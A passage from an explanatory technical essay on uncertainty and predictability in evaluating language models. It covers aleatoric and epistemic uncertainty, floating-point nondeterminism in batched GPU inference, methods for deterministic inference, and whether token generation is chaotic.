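*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2025) attributes the confusion to a lack of separate terms for different quantities. Researchers use "aleatoric" for the uncertainty that would remain in a model's predictions after unlimited data, the model's current estimate of that remaining uncertainty, the spread of the training data and the spread of the evaluation data. These quantities can differ. For example, if a developer trains a model on tosses of a bent coin and tests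 it on tosses of a fair one, the training and evaluation data have different spreads.

"Epistemic uncertainty" can likewise mean the amount by which unlimited data would reduce the uncertainty of the predictions, the uncertainty about the model's parameters, or the information the next observation is expected to provide about those parameters. A model's parameters can stay uncertain after its predictions are settled. For example, if the predictions depend only on the product of two weights, and the data show that it is 6, the weights could still be 2 and 3 or 1 and 6.

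Bickford Smith and colleagues propose defining uncertainty in terms of a decision and a loss function, which measures how bad each mistake is. Uncertainty is then the loss a person expects from the best available action, given their current beliefs. Suppose a forecaster thinks a coin is equally likely to land heads 40 percent or 60 percent of the time, and the loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the result (1 for heads, 0 for tails). The best forecast is 0.5, with an expected loss of 0.25. After unlimited tosses, the forecaster would know the rate, and the expected loss would be 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, whichever rate is correct. So 0.01 of the original uncertainty is reducible and the remaining 0.24 is irreducible.

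That division assumes the forecaster records only results. If they also film every launch, and their learning method can use the footage, most of the 0.24 becomes reducible. Bickford Smith and colleagues therefore define the division by the loss function, the learning method and the policy for gathering data. Since nobody has unlimited data, they also recommend estimating how much a finite batch would help.

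### The case for keeping the labels

The critics would keep the two terms. Kirchhof and colleagues agree that the terms convey roughly what a method is for and are still useful for deciding which training data to collect next, but they ask authors to define them each time. Chabridon (2020), in a lecture that cites Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, adds that the terms help reduce uncertainty in the short run and make an analysis more transparent to decision-makers.

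Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen give a reason that matters more for safety. When the same unknown quantity affects several events, those events are statistically dependent. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model's failure rate on a certain kind of task is equally likely to be 10 percent or 50 percent. The chance of failure in one trial is then 30 percent. If the evaluator treats this as pure chance in each trial, the probability of three failures in a row comes out as 0.3³, or 2.7 percent. But the same unknown rate applies to all three trials, so the correct figure is the average of 0.1³ and 0.5³, which is 6.3 percent, more than twice the first estimate.

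A forecast of one trial would not reveal this mistake. *The use of multiple models within an organisation* (2020) explains that when only one toss of a coin matters, doubt about the coin's fairness and doubt about how the toss will land combine into a single uncertainty. The two doubts have different effects only over several tosses.

The two kinds of uncertainty also mix when engineers estimate randomness from data. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of wind on a building. The wind is aleatory, but engineers learn its statistics from past measurements. Li and colleagues therefore class the description of that randomness as epistemic, since it improves with more data. An evaluator's estimate of a success rate improves in the same way.

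### Uncertainty of the model and uncertainty about the model

Most of this machine-learning work concerns a model's uncertainty about the world, such as whether a photograph shows a dog. An evaluator, however, is uncertain about what the model will do. Suppose a chatbot always replies "50 percent" when asked for the probability that a fair coin will land heads. The evaluator can predict that reply perfectly, even though the chatbot can't predict the coin. If someone instead asks the chatbot to name any prime number below 100, the evaluator can't tell which one it will name, even if it can list all 25.

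Reducible and irreducible uncertainty are related, because a model's replies often vary more when it does not know the answer. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 methods of estimating uncertainty on three families of language models. The two methods that performed best overall check how far several sampled answers agree. But a model that makes the same mistake every time would look certain on such a measure.

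Ou and colleagues also consider the aleatoric–epistemic split too crude for language models. They sort uncertainty by whether it arises in the input, the weights, the next-token probabilities, or the procedure that turns those probabilities into text. This division is useful to evaluators because an observer may be able to hold some of these sources fixed but not others.

### The Predictable AI framework

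Zhou, Casares and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable artificial intelligence*, provide a formal definition of uncertainty about the model. They separate the "base" problem, which the AI system has to solve, from the "alt" problem of predicting whether it will succeed. A predictor for the alt problem does not need to reproduce the system's output. It receives a description of the item i, the system s and the user u, and gives probabilities for V, a measure of the outcome such as correctness or safety. The unpredictability, Q, is the lowest expected error that any allowed predictor can achieve:

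Q = min E[S(p̂(V | i, s, u), v)]

Here p̂ is a predictor's forecast, v is the actual outcome and S is a scoring rule that penalises bad forecasts. The expectation E averages over the items, systems and users that will occur, and over the outcomes. The minimum is over a family of predictors that can be trained and run within a budget. A common choice for S is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0.

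The two earlier systems that average 70 percent illustrate the definition. One always fails the same items, while the other has a 70 percent chance of passing each item. A predictor with no information about which item comes next will forecast 0.7 for either system, with an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If the predictor is given the item and the system's pass rate on that item, its expected score falls to 0 for the first system but stays at 0.21 for the second.

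Zhou and colleagues also describe a competition in which AI agents carried out navigation tasks. Forecasts based on the average success rate of all the agents had a Brier score of 0.248. Using each agent's own success rate reduced the score to 0.176, and adding all the task features reduced it to 0.148. Because Q is a minimum and a better predictor might have scored lower, 0.148 is only an upper bound on the unpredictability for an observer with this information.

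Zhou and colleagues make a mistake in their example of a program that sends each customer complaint to one of five departments at random. They state that the best predictor could correctly anticipate the program's success or failure only 20 percent of the time, but a predictor that always expected failure would be right 80 percent of the time. Their conclusion that random behaviour makes success harder to predict still holds if predictions are measured by the Brier score instead, where lower is better. The best forecast for the random program is a 0.2 chance of success, which has an expected score of 0.16, while the best forecast for a program that is always right or always wrong scores 0.

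They treat this program's randomness as aleatoric, meaning that no computable predictor could remove it. But if the program uses a pseudo-random generator, a predictor with the seed can compute every choice. Whether the 0.16 is irreducible therefore depends on whether the description of the system includes the seed.

### Irreducible for whom

A working definition therefore has to specify the observer. Unpredictability is irreducible for an observer if, with certain stated conditions held fixed, it would remain even for the best predictor limited to the information and computing the observer is allowed.

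The definition refers to what an observer may know, because people often fail to use the information they have. Zhou and colleagues report experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux in which people predicted whether an AI system would succeed. Their average Brier score was about 0.25, the same as answering "50 percent" every time, compared with 0.15 for a calibrated predictor. That difference counts as reducible even though the participants did not reduce it.

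The table shows how the definition applies to a model that is asked whether 91 is prime. The model answers correctly with probability 0.731 and uses a fresh seed each time. The last column gives the expected Brier score of the observer's forecast for the next answer.

| Observer | What they may know | What they may hold fixed | Computing allowed | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User asking for the first time | The request | The wording | None before the reply | 0.25, from a forecast of 50 percent |
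| Outside evaluator | The results of earlier trials | The wording and any settings the service offers | 1,000 trials | Just above 0.197 |
| Developer | The weights, logits and settings, but not the next seed | The model version and settings | A calculation of the logits | 0.197, without any trials |
| Someone who can replay the exact computation | The complete starting state, including the seed | Everything | One full run | 0 |

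The developer's inside knowledge makes the evaluator's 1,000 trials unnecessary, but it hardly improves the forecast of the next answer. The 0.197 is irreducible for both of them without the seed. Someone who can replay the computation can remove it, but only by running the model.

The evaluator could also remove the variation by fixing the seed, if the service allows it. The score would then describe the model with only that seed, while users would still get answers generated with other seeds.

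## Why the same request can give different answers

Fixing the seed or using greedy decoding reproduces a text only if the logits stay the same. They often change slightly between runs because computers round the results of arithmetic and do not always add numbers in the same order.

### Why the order of a sum matters

Computers usually store fractions and very large numbers in a floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. The double-precision format keeps about 16 decimal digits. Around 10^16, double-precision numbers are 2 apart, so a program that computes (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 rounds 10^16 + 1 to 10^16 and gets 0. If it computes (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 instead, it gets 1, although the two expressions are mathematically equal.

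Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which a program added 1, 0.01, 0.00001, 10^−10 and their negatives in 10,000 shuffled orders. The correct total is 0, but the program produced 102 different totals, all within 10^−16 of 0.

Language models usually run in less precise number formats to save memory and time. BF16 and FP16 both use 16 bits per number, but BF16 keeps 7 binary digits after the leading 1 and FP16 keeps 10. FP32 uses 32 bits and keeps 23. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16. The next BF16 number above 1 is about 1.0078, so the computer rounds anything between 1 and 1.0039 down to 1. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, and the total of 1.0043 rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds down to 1, and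 adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1. In FP32, both orders give the same total.

### From other people's requests to a different word

Most large models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips with many cores that calculate at the same time. Each logit depends on many long sums. A kernel, the GPU program that carries out one type of operation, can give a whole sum to one core or split it among several.

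The fastest way for a GPU to add numbers depends on how many requests it is processing. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) illustrates this with the sum of four numbers, a, b, c and d. With one request, one core can add a and b while another adds c and d, which gives (a + b) + (c + d). With four requests, there are enough sums for each core to have its own, and a core that adds the numbers one by one computes ((a + b) + c) + d. The two results can differ because of rounding.

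A commercial service processes many users' requests together in a batch to use the GPU more efficiently. The size of the batch depends on how many people are using the service at that moment, and it changes how the GPU divides the work. When a user sends the same request twice, the GPU may therefore compute the logits by adding numbers in a different order the second time. The other users' texts don't enter the calculation of that user's logits.

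According to Thinking Machines Lab, most of the variation that users see comes from changes in the batch. Engineers often attribute it instead to the GPU's cores finishing in an unpredictable order and the chip adding their results as they arrive. Some kernels do work like this, but the lab says the ones that language models use to generate text normally add in a fixed order for a given batch size. When the lab multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times, it got exactly the same result each time.

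The lab then asked Qwen3-235B, a model with 235 billion weights, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding. It got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, which led up to Feynman's birthplace. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the lab repeated the experiment with kernels that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts matched.

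Such a flip can happen only when two tokens are nearly tied. Suppose the best token has a logit of 2.00 and the runner-up 1.99. If a different order of summation lowers the first by 0.01 and raises the second by 0.005, greedy decoding will choose the runner-up. In general, a competitor overtakes the leader if its logit gains on the leader's by more than the gap between them. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, switched a small model called TinyLlama between BF16 and FP16 and found that a typical logit moved by about 0.026. The prime number example has a logit margin of 1, so errors of that size would not change its greedy answer.

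Sampling with a fixed seed is also sensitive to these errors. Suppose a change in batch size reduces the margin in that example from 1 to 0.97. At temperature 1, the probability of "No" falls from 0.731 to 0.725, which moves the point on the line where "No" ends and "Yes" begins. In the toy generator, seed 46 gives a first draw of 0.73 both times, but this draw selects "No" before the change and "Yes" after it. The other 99 seeds give the same answer as before.

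The same error has less effect when one token is almost certain to be chosen. If "No" had a probability of 0.990, reducing its margin by 0.03 would lower the probability only to 0.9897. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, found this pattern in four models on four types of chip. They ran each request 50 times in BF16, alongside randomly chosen questions, and recorded the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each step. About 90 percent of these probabilities barely changed, and only about 1 percent varied by as much as 5 percentage points between runs. The large variations occurred at probabilities between roughly 0.1 and 0.9. The logits varied by similar amounts at every probability, so the difference came from the softmax.

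Fu and colleagues also found little difference between models with 270 million and 12 billion weights. They suggest that evaluators could estimate a model's sensitivity from one run by counting the steps at which several tokens had substantial probabilities. They did not test whether these estimates predict changes in benchmark scores.

### How much the number format matters

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on scores by running four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of GPU type (two types), GPU count (two or four) and batch size (8, 16 or 32 requests). They repeated the experiment in BF16, FP16 and FP32. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 combinations, in percentage points, on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. The first two models are reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer.

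| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 | Variation in length in BF16 (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 9,190 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 9,349 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 211 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 119 |

One problem is worth 3.3 points on this benchmark, so the largest value equals nearly three problems. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's accuracy varied by 1.04 points in BF16 and 0.12 in FP32. The reasoning models probably vary more because they write more, which gives them more chances to reach a near-tie between two tokens, and because one changed token can alter everything after it. In one case, the most likely word changed with the set-up: the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent on one, but "have" 46.65 percent and "know" 46.64 percent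 on another.

FP32 removed nearly all of the variation. On MATH500, just over 2 percent of the answers from the first model in the table still differed between set-ups, compared with more than 90 percent in BF16. FP16 was usually more stable than BF16, though not for the second model on AIME'24.

The same group also tested sampling at temperature 0.7 across six combinations of batch size and number of GPUs. With 16 trials per problem on AIME'24, the average accuracy of the first model varied by 1.7 points in BF16, 0.8 in FP16 and 1.2 in FP32. With 64 trials, it varied by 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 points. Yuan and colleagues attribute this variation largely to limited precision and conclude that evaluators who use BF16 may need substantially more runs.

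These results are weak evidence for that conclusion. If a model's success rate were 10 or 90 percent on every problem, using new seeds would make its average vary by about 1.4 points with 16 trials per problem and 0.7 points with 64. The reported figures are about this large. Changing the arithmetic therefore seems to have much the same effect as changing the seed, and running enough trials with different seeds averages out both.

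Fu and colleagues found more variation with larger batches when they used one GPU and changed the other requests in the batch. Yuan and colleagues found more variation with smaller batches when they compared runs on different numbers of GPUs. Because their setups differed, both results could be correct. Neither shows that a particular batch size is safe in general.

Du and colleagues tested the effect of number format alone by running the same models on the same GPU with greedy decoding in BF16 and FP16. Repeated runs in one format matched exactly, but switching formats changed the text for 49 to 100 percent of requests, depending on the model and benchmark. With TinyLlama on a set of school mathematics problems, 59 of 100 texts differed. In 30 of those 59 cases, the two highest-scoring tokens were exactly tied at the step where the texts diverged.

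Average accuracy can hide such changes. Another model, Qwen2.5-3B, answered 27 percent of the problems correctly in one format and 28 percent in the other. But 19 of the 100 problems were answered correctly in only one format, 9 in the first and 10 in the second. The effect depends on the model and the task. Llama-3.2-3B answered 66 percent of the problems correctly, and only 2 percent of its answers changed between right and wrong. In a programming test, Qwen2.5-3B wrote the same text in both formats for only 26 percent of the problems, but on almost 98 percent its two programs either both passed or both failed.

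The group also tried recalculating the logits in FP32 from the model's final list of numbers whenever the logit margin fell below 0.001, which happened at about 1 percent of steps. This raised the share of matching TinyLlama texts on the mathematics problems from 41 to 63 percent and slowed the model by less than 4 percent. Recalculating at every step worked slightly less well, because it changed some choices that had already matched. The benefit disappeared with batches of eight or more, because too much of the error then came from earlier parts of the calculation.

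### Making the arithmetic repeat

A batch-invariant kernel adds the numbers for each request in the same order regardless of batch size. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the kernels for the three operations in its model that involve long sums. One is attention, in which the model combines information from earlier tokens. An ordinary kernel may split 1,000 earlier tokens into four pieces of 250 to keep the cores busy, then split them differently when the batch changes. The new kernel fixes the piece size at 256, so it always splits them into three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

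Deterministic software is slower because the kernel can no longer use the fastest method for each batch. In the lab's test, ordinary software took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 short replies on one GPU. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and an improved attention kernel reduced this to 42.

*LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes checking the output after it is generated. The system generates candidate tokens with ordinary fast kernels but does not show them to the user at first. After a fixed number of steps, it passes them through the model again, all at once. This second pass always has the same size, so it always adds numbers in the same order.

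Suppose the system generates three candidate tokens. If the second pass selects the same three, the system accepts them, along with a fourth that the pass produces. If the pass selects a different second token, the system keeps the first candidate, replaces the second, discards the third and continues from there. It also replaces the intermediate results stored during fast generation, because small errors in them could affect later tokens.

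This can be quick because a GPU checks many tokens in parallel much faster than it generates them one by one, and most candidates are correct. In one of the group's tests, more than half of the requests needed no corrections. Checking more tokens at once is more efficient but wastes more work when a token fails. The system had to regenerate 7 percent of its tokens when it checked 32 at a time, compared with 46 percent when it checked 256. It therefore checks short stretches from several requests together.

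Zhao and colleagues keep the ordinary kernels but control the batch size. Their system, CoRun, processes each user's request separately, then generates the replies together in batches of exactly 256, filling any empty places with dummy tokens. It also ties the random number generator to each request, so a request gets the same draws wherever it sits in the batch. This works well on a busy server, but if only one user is active, nearly all the GPU's computation goes to dummy tokens.

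The table shows the measured slowdowns, including those in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). SGLang and vLLM are open-source inference engines, programs that run language models for many users at once.

| Method | Source and test | Cost compared with ordinary operation |
|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels in vLLM | Thinking Machines Lab, 8-billion-weight model | 62 percent more time |
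| Batch-invariant kernels in SGLang | LMSYS, 8-billion-weight model | 34 percent more time on average |
| Batch-invariant kernels in SGLang | Gond and colleagues, 8-billion-weight model | 24 to 36 percent fewer tokens per second |
| Batch-invariant kernels in vLLM 0.25.0 | Zhao and colleagues, three much larger models | Up to 74 percent fewer tokens per second |
| Checking afterwards (LLM-42) | Gond and colleagues, one request in 11 deterministic | 2 percent fewer tokens per second |
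| Fixed batch size (CoRun) | Zhao and colleagues, one step for 32 requests | 33 milliseconds instead of 19 (88 with batch-invariant kernels) |
| FP32 throughout | Yuan and colleagues | Twice the memory and time |

The two SGLang results agree well, since a run that takes 34 percent longer produces about 26 percent fewer tokens per second. The much larger loss in vLLM comes from bigger models and different workloads. It is also the worst case reported by a group with a competing system, so it should not be taken as typical.

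LLM-42 has the smallest slowdown in the table because it checks only the requests that need to be repeatable. With batch-invariant kernels, a single such request slows down the whole batch. In Gond and colleagues' test, adding one repeatable request to ten ordinary ones cut SGLang's speed to 415 tokens per second, while LLM-42 generated 911. When every request had to be repeatable, LLM-42 was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in all but one test, in which it was 6 percent slower.

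CoRun guarantees the same output only if the model weights, hardware, software, number format and number of GPUs sharing the model stay the same. Zhao and colleagues' proof of this assumes that each kernel works as they describe, and they tested it on only 32 requests per model, with at most 8 tokens per reply. FP32 makes outputs agree better across different hardware but does not guarantee that they will be identical.

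### Who offers repeatable output

Anyone who runs an open model on their own machines can already get repeatable output. SGLang has had a deterministic mode, enabled with one option, since version 0.5.3. Each request can have its own seed, so the mode also works at temperatures above zero. As of September 2025, it did not support mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, or guarantee repeatability when more than two GPUs shared a model. vLLM has a batch-invariant mode, which Zhao and colleagues ran on large mixture-of-experts models in 2026. They also report that DeepSeek uses deterministic execution with its V4 model to find faults and make later stages of training reproducible.

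Commercial services promise less. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI gave users a code for tracking changes to the system but promised only "mostly consistent" output in its 2024 documentation, even with a fixed seed. Outside evaluators of such a service cannot control the batch size or choose the kernels. The cost of a stronger guarantee is one reason for providers not to offer it, since most of their customers do not need identical text. LMSYS itself recommends SGLang's deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

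### Where physical randomness enters

None of the variation described so far requires physical randomness. Rounding follows fixed rules, and for a given batch the kernels normally add numbers in a fixed order. An operator who recorded the seed and the size of every batch could, in principle, repeat a reply exactly on the same equipment, but the variation is irreducible for a user who can't see this information.

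Physical randomness can enter through the seed. If the programmer does not choose a seed, the software usually gets one from the operating system, which collects unpredictable bits from sources such as the exact timing of events in the machine. Many processors also contain a circuit that turns electrical noise into random bits. Whether this noise involves objective chance is a question for physics.

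Timing is another source of variation. The size of a batch depends on when other people send their requests and how long those requests take to cross the network. Timing can also matter inside the chip, where some kernels add results in the order the cores finish. Thinking Machines Lab says such kernels are rare in text generation but more common in training. A deterministic mode removes the effect of timing on the text, although the reply's arrival time may still vary.

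Hardware faults are harder to exclude. A cosmic ray or a failing component can change a stored 0 to a 1, or the reverse. The effect depends on which bit changes. If a weight of 0.5 is stored in BF16, changing its last bit gives 0.504, which will rarely matter. Changing the highest bit of the part that records the number's size gives about 1.7 × 10^38, which would probably ruin the output. Memory in data centres usually includes extra bits that let the hardware detect and correct most such errors. An uncorrected fault could alter one reply, or every reply until someone reloads the weights.

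Replaying a computation with the same seed, program and batch sizes guarantees the same output only if the hardware works correctly. But faults like these can't explain the ordinary variation at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab removed all of that variation from its 1,000 replies by changing the kernels, without changing the hardware.

### The case against deterministic inference

Joshi and colleagues think the effort to make models repeatable is a mistake. They argue that a language model represents a probability distribution over replies, and that reducing it to one reply per request hides what an evaluator most needs to know. They claim that deterministic evaluation is misleading in four ways:

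- A model can look reliable on one version of an instruction but fail when someone rephrases it.
- Abilities that appear as models grow larger can be visible in repeated samples but absent from greedy output.
- Methods that sample several chains of reasoning and compare the answers become less accurate when every chain is the same.
- Dangerous replies may appear only after many samples, so a single greedy run can make a model look safer than it is.

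The first point is mainly a reason to test more versions of an instruction, which an evaluator can do with or without deterministic inference. The other three are good arguments against relying on a single greedy reply. For example, if a model has a 1 percent chance of giving a dangerous reply, greedy decoding may never produce it, while 300 independent samples have a 95 percent chance of including one.

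But these arguments do not count against repeatable arithmetic. Joshi and colleagues include "no sampling" in their definition of bitwise determinism, the strictest kind of repeatability they discuss, but SGLang's deterministic mode can sample at any temperature and reproduce the result from the request and the seed. In Zhao and colleagues' test, CoRun also repeated its output exactly at temperature 0.6.

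When the arithmetic is repeatable, an evaluator can still run the prime number example with every seed and see both the right and the wrong answers. The evaluator can also reproduce any wrong answer and study how the model reached it. This helps with the dangerous replies that worry Joshi and colleagues, because a developer who finds one among 300 samples can reproduce it from its seed.

Their argument does apply when a test at temperature zero is meant to predict how an ordinary service will behave. In the Feynman experiment, the ordinary kernels produced both "Queens, New York" and "New York City", while the deterministic kernels produced only one text. Running more seeds would not reveal the other birthplace, because greedy decoding does not use seeds. To learn how often users will see each version, an evaluator has to repeat the request on the service itself, preferably at both busy and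 quiet times.

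## How small differences grow, and what full knowledge of a program allows

A tiny rounding error can change one word of a model's reply, which can then change much of what follows, as in the Feynman experiment. Weather forecasters have a similar problem. In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz studied a model of moving air with only three variables and found that tiny differences in the starting values grew until two forecasts had nothing in common. Farid (2026) explains in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* that this sensitivity limits how far ahead forecasters can predict the weather, however accurate their initial data are.

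Mathematicians call this behaviour chaos, and several researchers have claimed that language models are chaotic too. If they are right, an evaluator would gain little by knowing a system's state more precisely.

### The horizon of a forecast

A chaotic system is deterministic, so two copies that start in exactly the same state stay together forever. Copies that start slightly apart separate, on average at an exponential rate. If the initial difference is δ, the difference after t steps is roughly

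d(t) = δ exp(λt)

The Lyapunov exponent, λ, is the average growth rate of a very small difference. A forecast fails once the difference reaches Δ, the largest error the forecaster can tolerate. Setting δ exp(λt) equal to Δ and taking logarithms gives the horizon:

t = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Extra precision helps little because the number of steps we can predict depends on the logarithm of the initial error, δ. Each halving of δ adds only (ln 2)/λ steps.

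The logistic map, a crude model of an animal population, shows how small differences grow. If x is the population as a share of its maximum, the next value is 4x(1 − x). The map's Lyapunov exponent is ln 2, about 0.693, so a small difference doubles at each step on average. The table tracks two populations that start 0.001 apart, with differences calculated before rounding.

| Step | Start at 0.300 | Start at 0.301 | Difference |
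|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3000 | 0.3010 | 0.0010 |
| 1 | 0.8400 | 0.8416 | 0.0016 |
| 2 | 0.5376 | 0.5332 | 0.0044 |
| 3 | 0.9943 | 0.9956 | 0.0012 |
| 4 | 0.0225 | 0.0176 | 0.0049 |
| 5 | 0.0879 | 0.0692 | 0.0187 |
| 6 | 0.3208 | 0.2576 | 0.0632 |
| 7 | 0.8716 | 0.7650 | 0.1066 |
| 8 | 0.4476 | 0.7190 | 0.2714 |

For a tolerable error of 0.25, the formula gives ln(250)/ln 2, or 8.0 steps, which agrees with the table. Measuring the initial population twice as accurately would extend the forecast by one step. A forecast 100 steps ahead would need an initial error below about 2 × 10^−31.

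### What is special about chaos

In the third step of the table, the difference shrinks, a possibility that the philosopher Charlotte Werndl thinks many accounts of chaos overlook. In *What Are the New Implications of Chaos for Unpredictability?* (2009), she points out that a Lyapunov exponent is an average over infinite time, and that over a finite period a difference can grow at any rate or even shrink. Lorenz's model has regions where errors shrink for a while. The horizon formula is therefore a rule of thumb, and a particular forecast may fail much earlier or later than the formula predicts.

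Werndl also denies that exponential growth of errors distinguishes chaotic systems from others. For example, in a savings account with a constant interest rate, each balance is a fixed multiple of the last, so an error of one dollar in the opening balance grows exponentially, but the account is not chaotic.

She proposes to define chaos by mixing, the way a drop of ink spreads through a glass of water. In a mixing system, old information eventually becomes almost useless. Suppose A is what an observer knew about the state n steps ago, and B is the event to predict now. For any margin ε, however small, there is some number of steps after which

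|P(B | A) − P(B)| < ε

Suppose an observer of the logistic map knows only that the population started between 0.300 and 0.301. The observer can easily forecast the next few values, but after 11 steps the possible values cover the whole range from 0 to 1. After 20 steps, the probability that the population is below one half is practically 50 percent, the same as for an observer who knew nothing about the starting value. Events that are far enough apart in time are practically independent, and Werndl compares them to coin tosses. By contrast, knowing the opening balance of a savings account always helps to predict later balances.

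Her result applies to an observer who knows the state only to within some range. The exact state of a chaotic system still determines its whole future. This hardly matters for physical systems, because no instrument can measure their exact state. But a computer stores every number with a limited number of digits, and an operator can read all of them.

### Why a program is not chaotic in the strict sense

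The Lyapunov exponent describes how arbitrarily small differences grow, but a program can't represent arbitrarily small differences. If two runs differ by much less than the gap between neighbouring numbers the computer can represent, it usually rounds them to the same values, and the runs are identical from then on.

A program with limited memory has a limited number of possible states. If it is deterministic and runs long enough, it must return to an earlier state, and from then on it repeats itself. The toy generator in the prime number example does so after 100 draws. Truly chaotic motion, by contrast, never settles into a cycle.

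Language models don't run long enough for this to matter. Farid notes that a model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, between 6 and about 100, so quantities defined for infinite time have to be replaced by finite-time versions. Generation also ends at a length limit, and the state never repeats before then because the text keeps growing.

A finite-time exponent measures the average growth rate over a stated number of steps. In the table, the difference grew from 0.001 to 0.2714 in eight steps, which gives ln(271.4)/8, or 0.70 per step. The result depends on the starting point, the number of steps and the size of the initial difference. It can still be useful, because an evaluator wants to know whether two runs will separate within a 500-token reply, not what they would do after infinitely many tokens. But according to Farid, no one has measured the finite-time exponent of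 token generation.

### Jumps and plateaus inside the network

In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) examined how a small change travels through a model's layers. They shifted the numbers that represent the input text by a small amount ε in a chosen direction, then measured how far the model's final list of numbers moved. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, mainly in FP32.

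The results fell into three regimes. The smallest changes disappeared in the rounding, so the output was identical to the last digit. Slightly larger changes survived the first rounding and then caused different rounding errors in later layers. In this "chaotic" regime, the output jumped by an amount that depended little on the direction of the change. When changes were large enough to outweigh the rounding errors, the model responded more strongly to changes in some directions than in others, as calculus predicts.

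The group also increased ε in many tiny steps and divided each change in the output by the step size. The median of this instability measure was 0 because most steps changed nothing. The mean was between about 260,000 and 8.8 million, depending on the model and the prompts, because dividing a rare jump by a tiny step size gives a very large value. For example, if only one step in a hundred changes the output, by 0.0001, and each step is 10^−12 long, that step scores 100 million and the mean is 1 million.

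So the huge mean does not imply a large change in what the model writes. Across the four combinations of model and prompt set, the output moved by at most 0.0146. In three of them, the lowest logit margin during a series matched the mean margin to four decimal places. In the fourth, the margin averaged 0.535 and never fell below 0.503, so the most likely token stayed well ahead.

Changes this small can affect the choice of token when two tokens are almost tied. Islam and colleagues took the prompt "The capital of France is" and adjusted the input until the two highest logits were nearly equal. They then varied the input in two directions, by at most 10^−8 in steps of 10^−10, and recorded which token won at each point of the grid. The winner differed in between 15.4 and 16.3 percent of pairs of neighbouring cells, compared with less than 1 percent if a single straight boundary had divided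 the grid. The grid contained roughly 800 separate regions. For this prompt, one token is normally well ahead, so the experiment does not show how often near-ties occur.

Islam and colleagues state that their result is "not a claim about the ideal mathematical condition number". A condition number measures how many times larger a small input change becomes in the output, and mathematicians define it for exact arithmetic. One of the group's tests supports this distinction. A single measurement of the amplification in one direction gave more than 900, although the exact function's maximum is 615. Averaging 100 measurements with slightly different inputs removed most of the rounding error and left a smooth response, with an amplification of about 600. Switching to BF16 or double precision moved the boundaries between the regimes but did not remove them.

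The paper attributes failure rates of 23 to 31 percent in systems of several cooperating agents to this instability without enough evidence. It takes the rates from other publications and tests no such system. It also doesn't measure a Lyapunov exponent, so "chaos" in its title means extreme sensitivity to rounding.

### From a hidden difference to a different word

In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) studied whole replies instead of single passes. They very slightly changed the numbers representing the prompts given to a small reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights, then let the model write with greedy decoding. They compared the model's internal state, token by token, across pairs of runs.

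In about 90 percent of pairs, both runs at first produced the same tokens, and the distance between their internal states sometimes shrank. Then one run produced a different token and the distance jumped. The runs were now continuing different texts, so their internal states separated quickly until the distance stopped growing. An exponential curve fitted these jumps poorly. Jaca and colleagues conclude that discrete tokens prevent a robust overall estimate of the Lyapunov exponent, and they recommend counting the tokens until the first difference instead.

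They also limited the model to a window of recent tokens and varied the window's length. With very short windows, the runs diverged almost at once. With intermediate windows, the runs never diverged, because the altered prompt dropped out of the window before it had changed any token. With longer windows, the prompt stayed in the window and the runs diverged again, after a delay.

Jaca and colleagues see these results as signs of a system near the edge of chaos. But a jump at the first different token would occur in any program that picks from a list and reads its own choices, whether or not small differences grow exponentially beforehand. The two explanations differ in how much greater precision would delay the first different token. Suppose an error shifts the logits by a similar amount at every step, and 1 step in 100 has a margin small enough for this shift to change the token. The first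 different token will then appear after 100 tokens on average. If near-ties of every size are about equally common, halving the error halves the share of vulnerable steps, so the average wait doubles to 200 tokens. In a chaotic system, halving the error would add only a fixed number of tokens to the wait.

Yuan and colleagues' experiments on number formats offer a rough test of how differences grow. Using FP32 instead of BF16 removed nearly all of the variation, which fits occasional near-ties much better than steady exponential growth. FP32 keeps 16 more binary digits than BF16, so its rounding errors are about 65,000 times smaller. If errors doubled with every token, this would delay the first difference by only 16 tokens, and a long chain of reasoning would still change almost every time. More precise arithmetic therefore seems to make language models considerably more repeatable, which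 it could not do for the weather.

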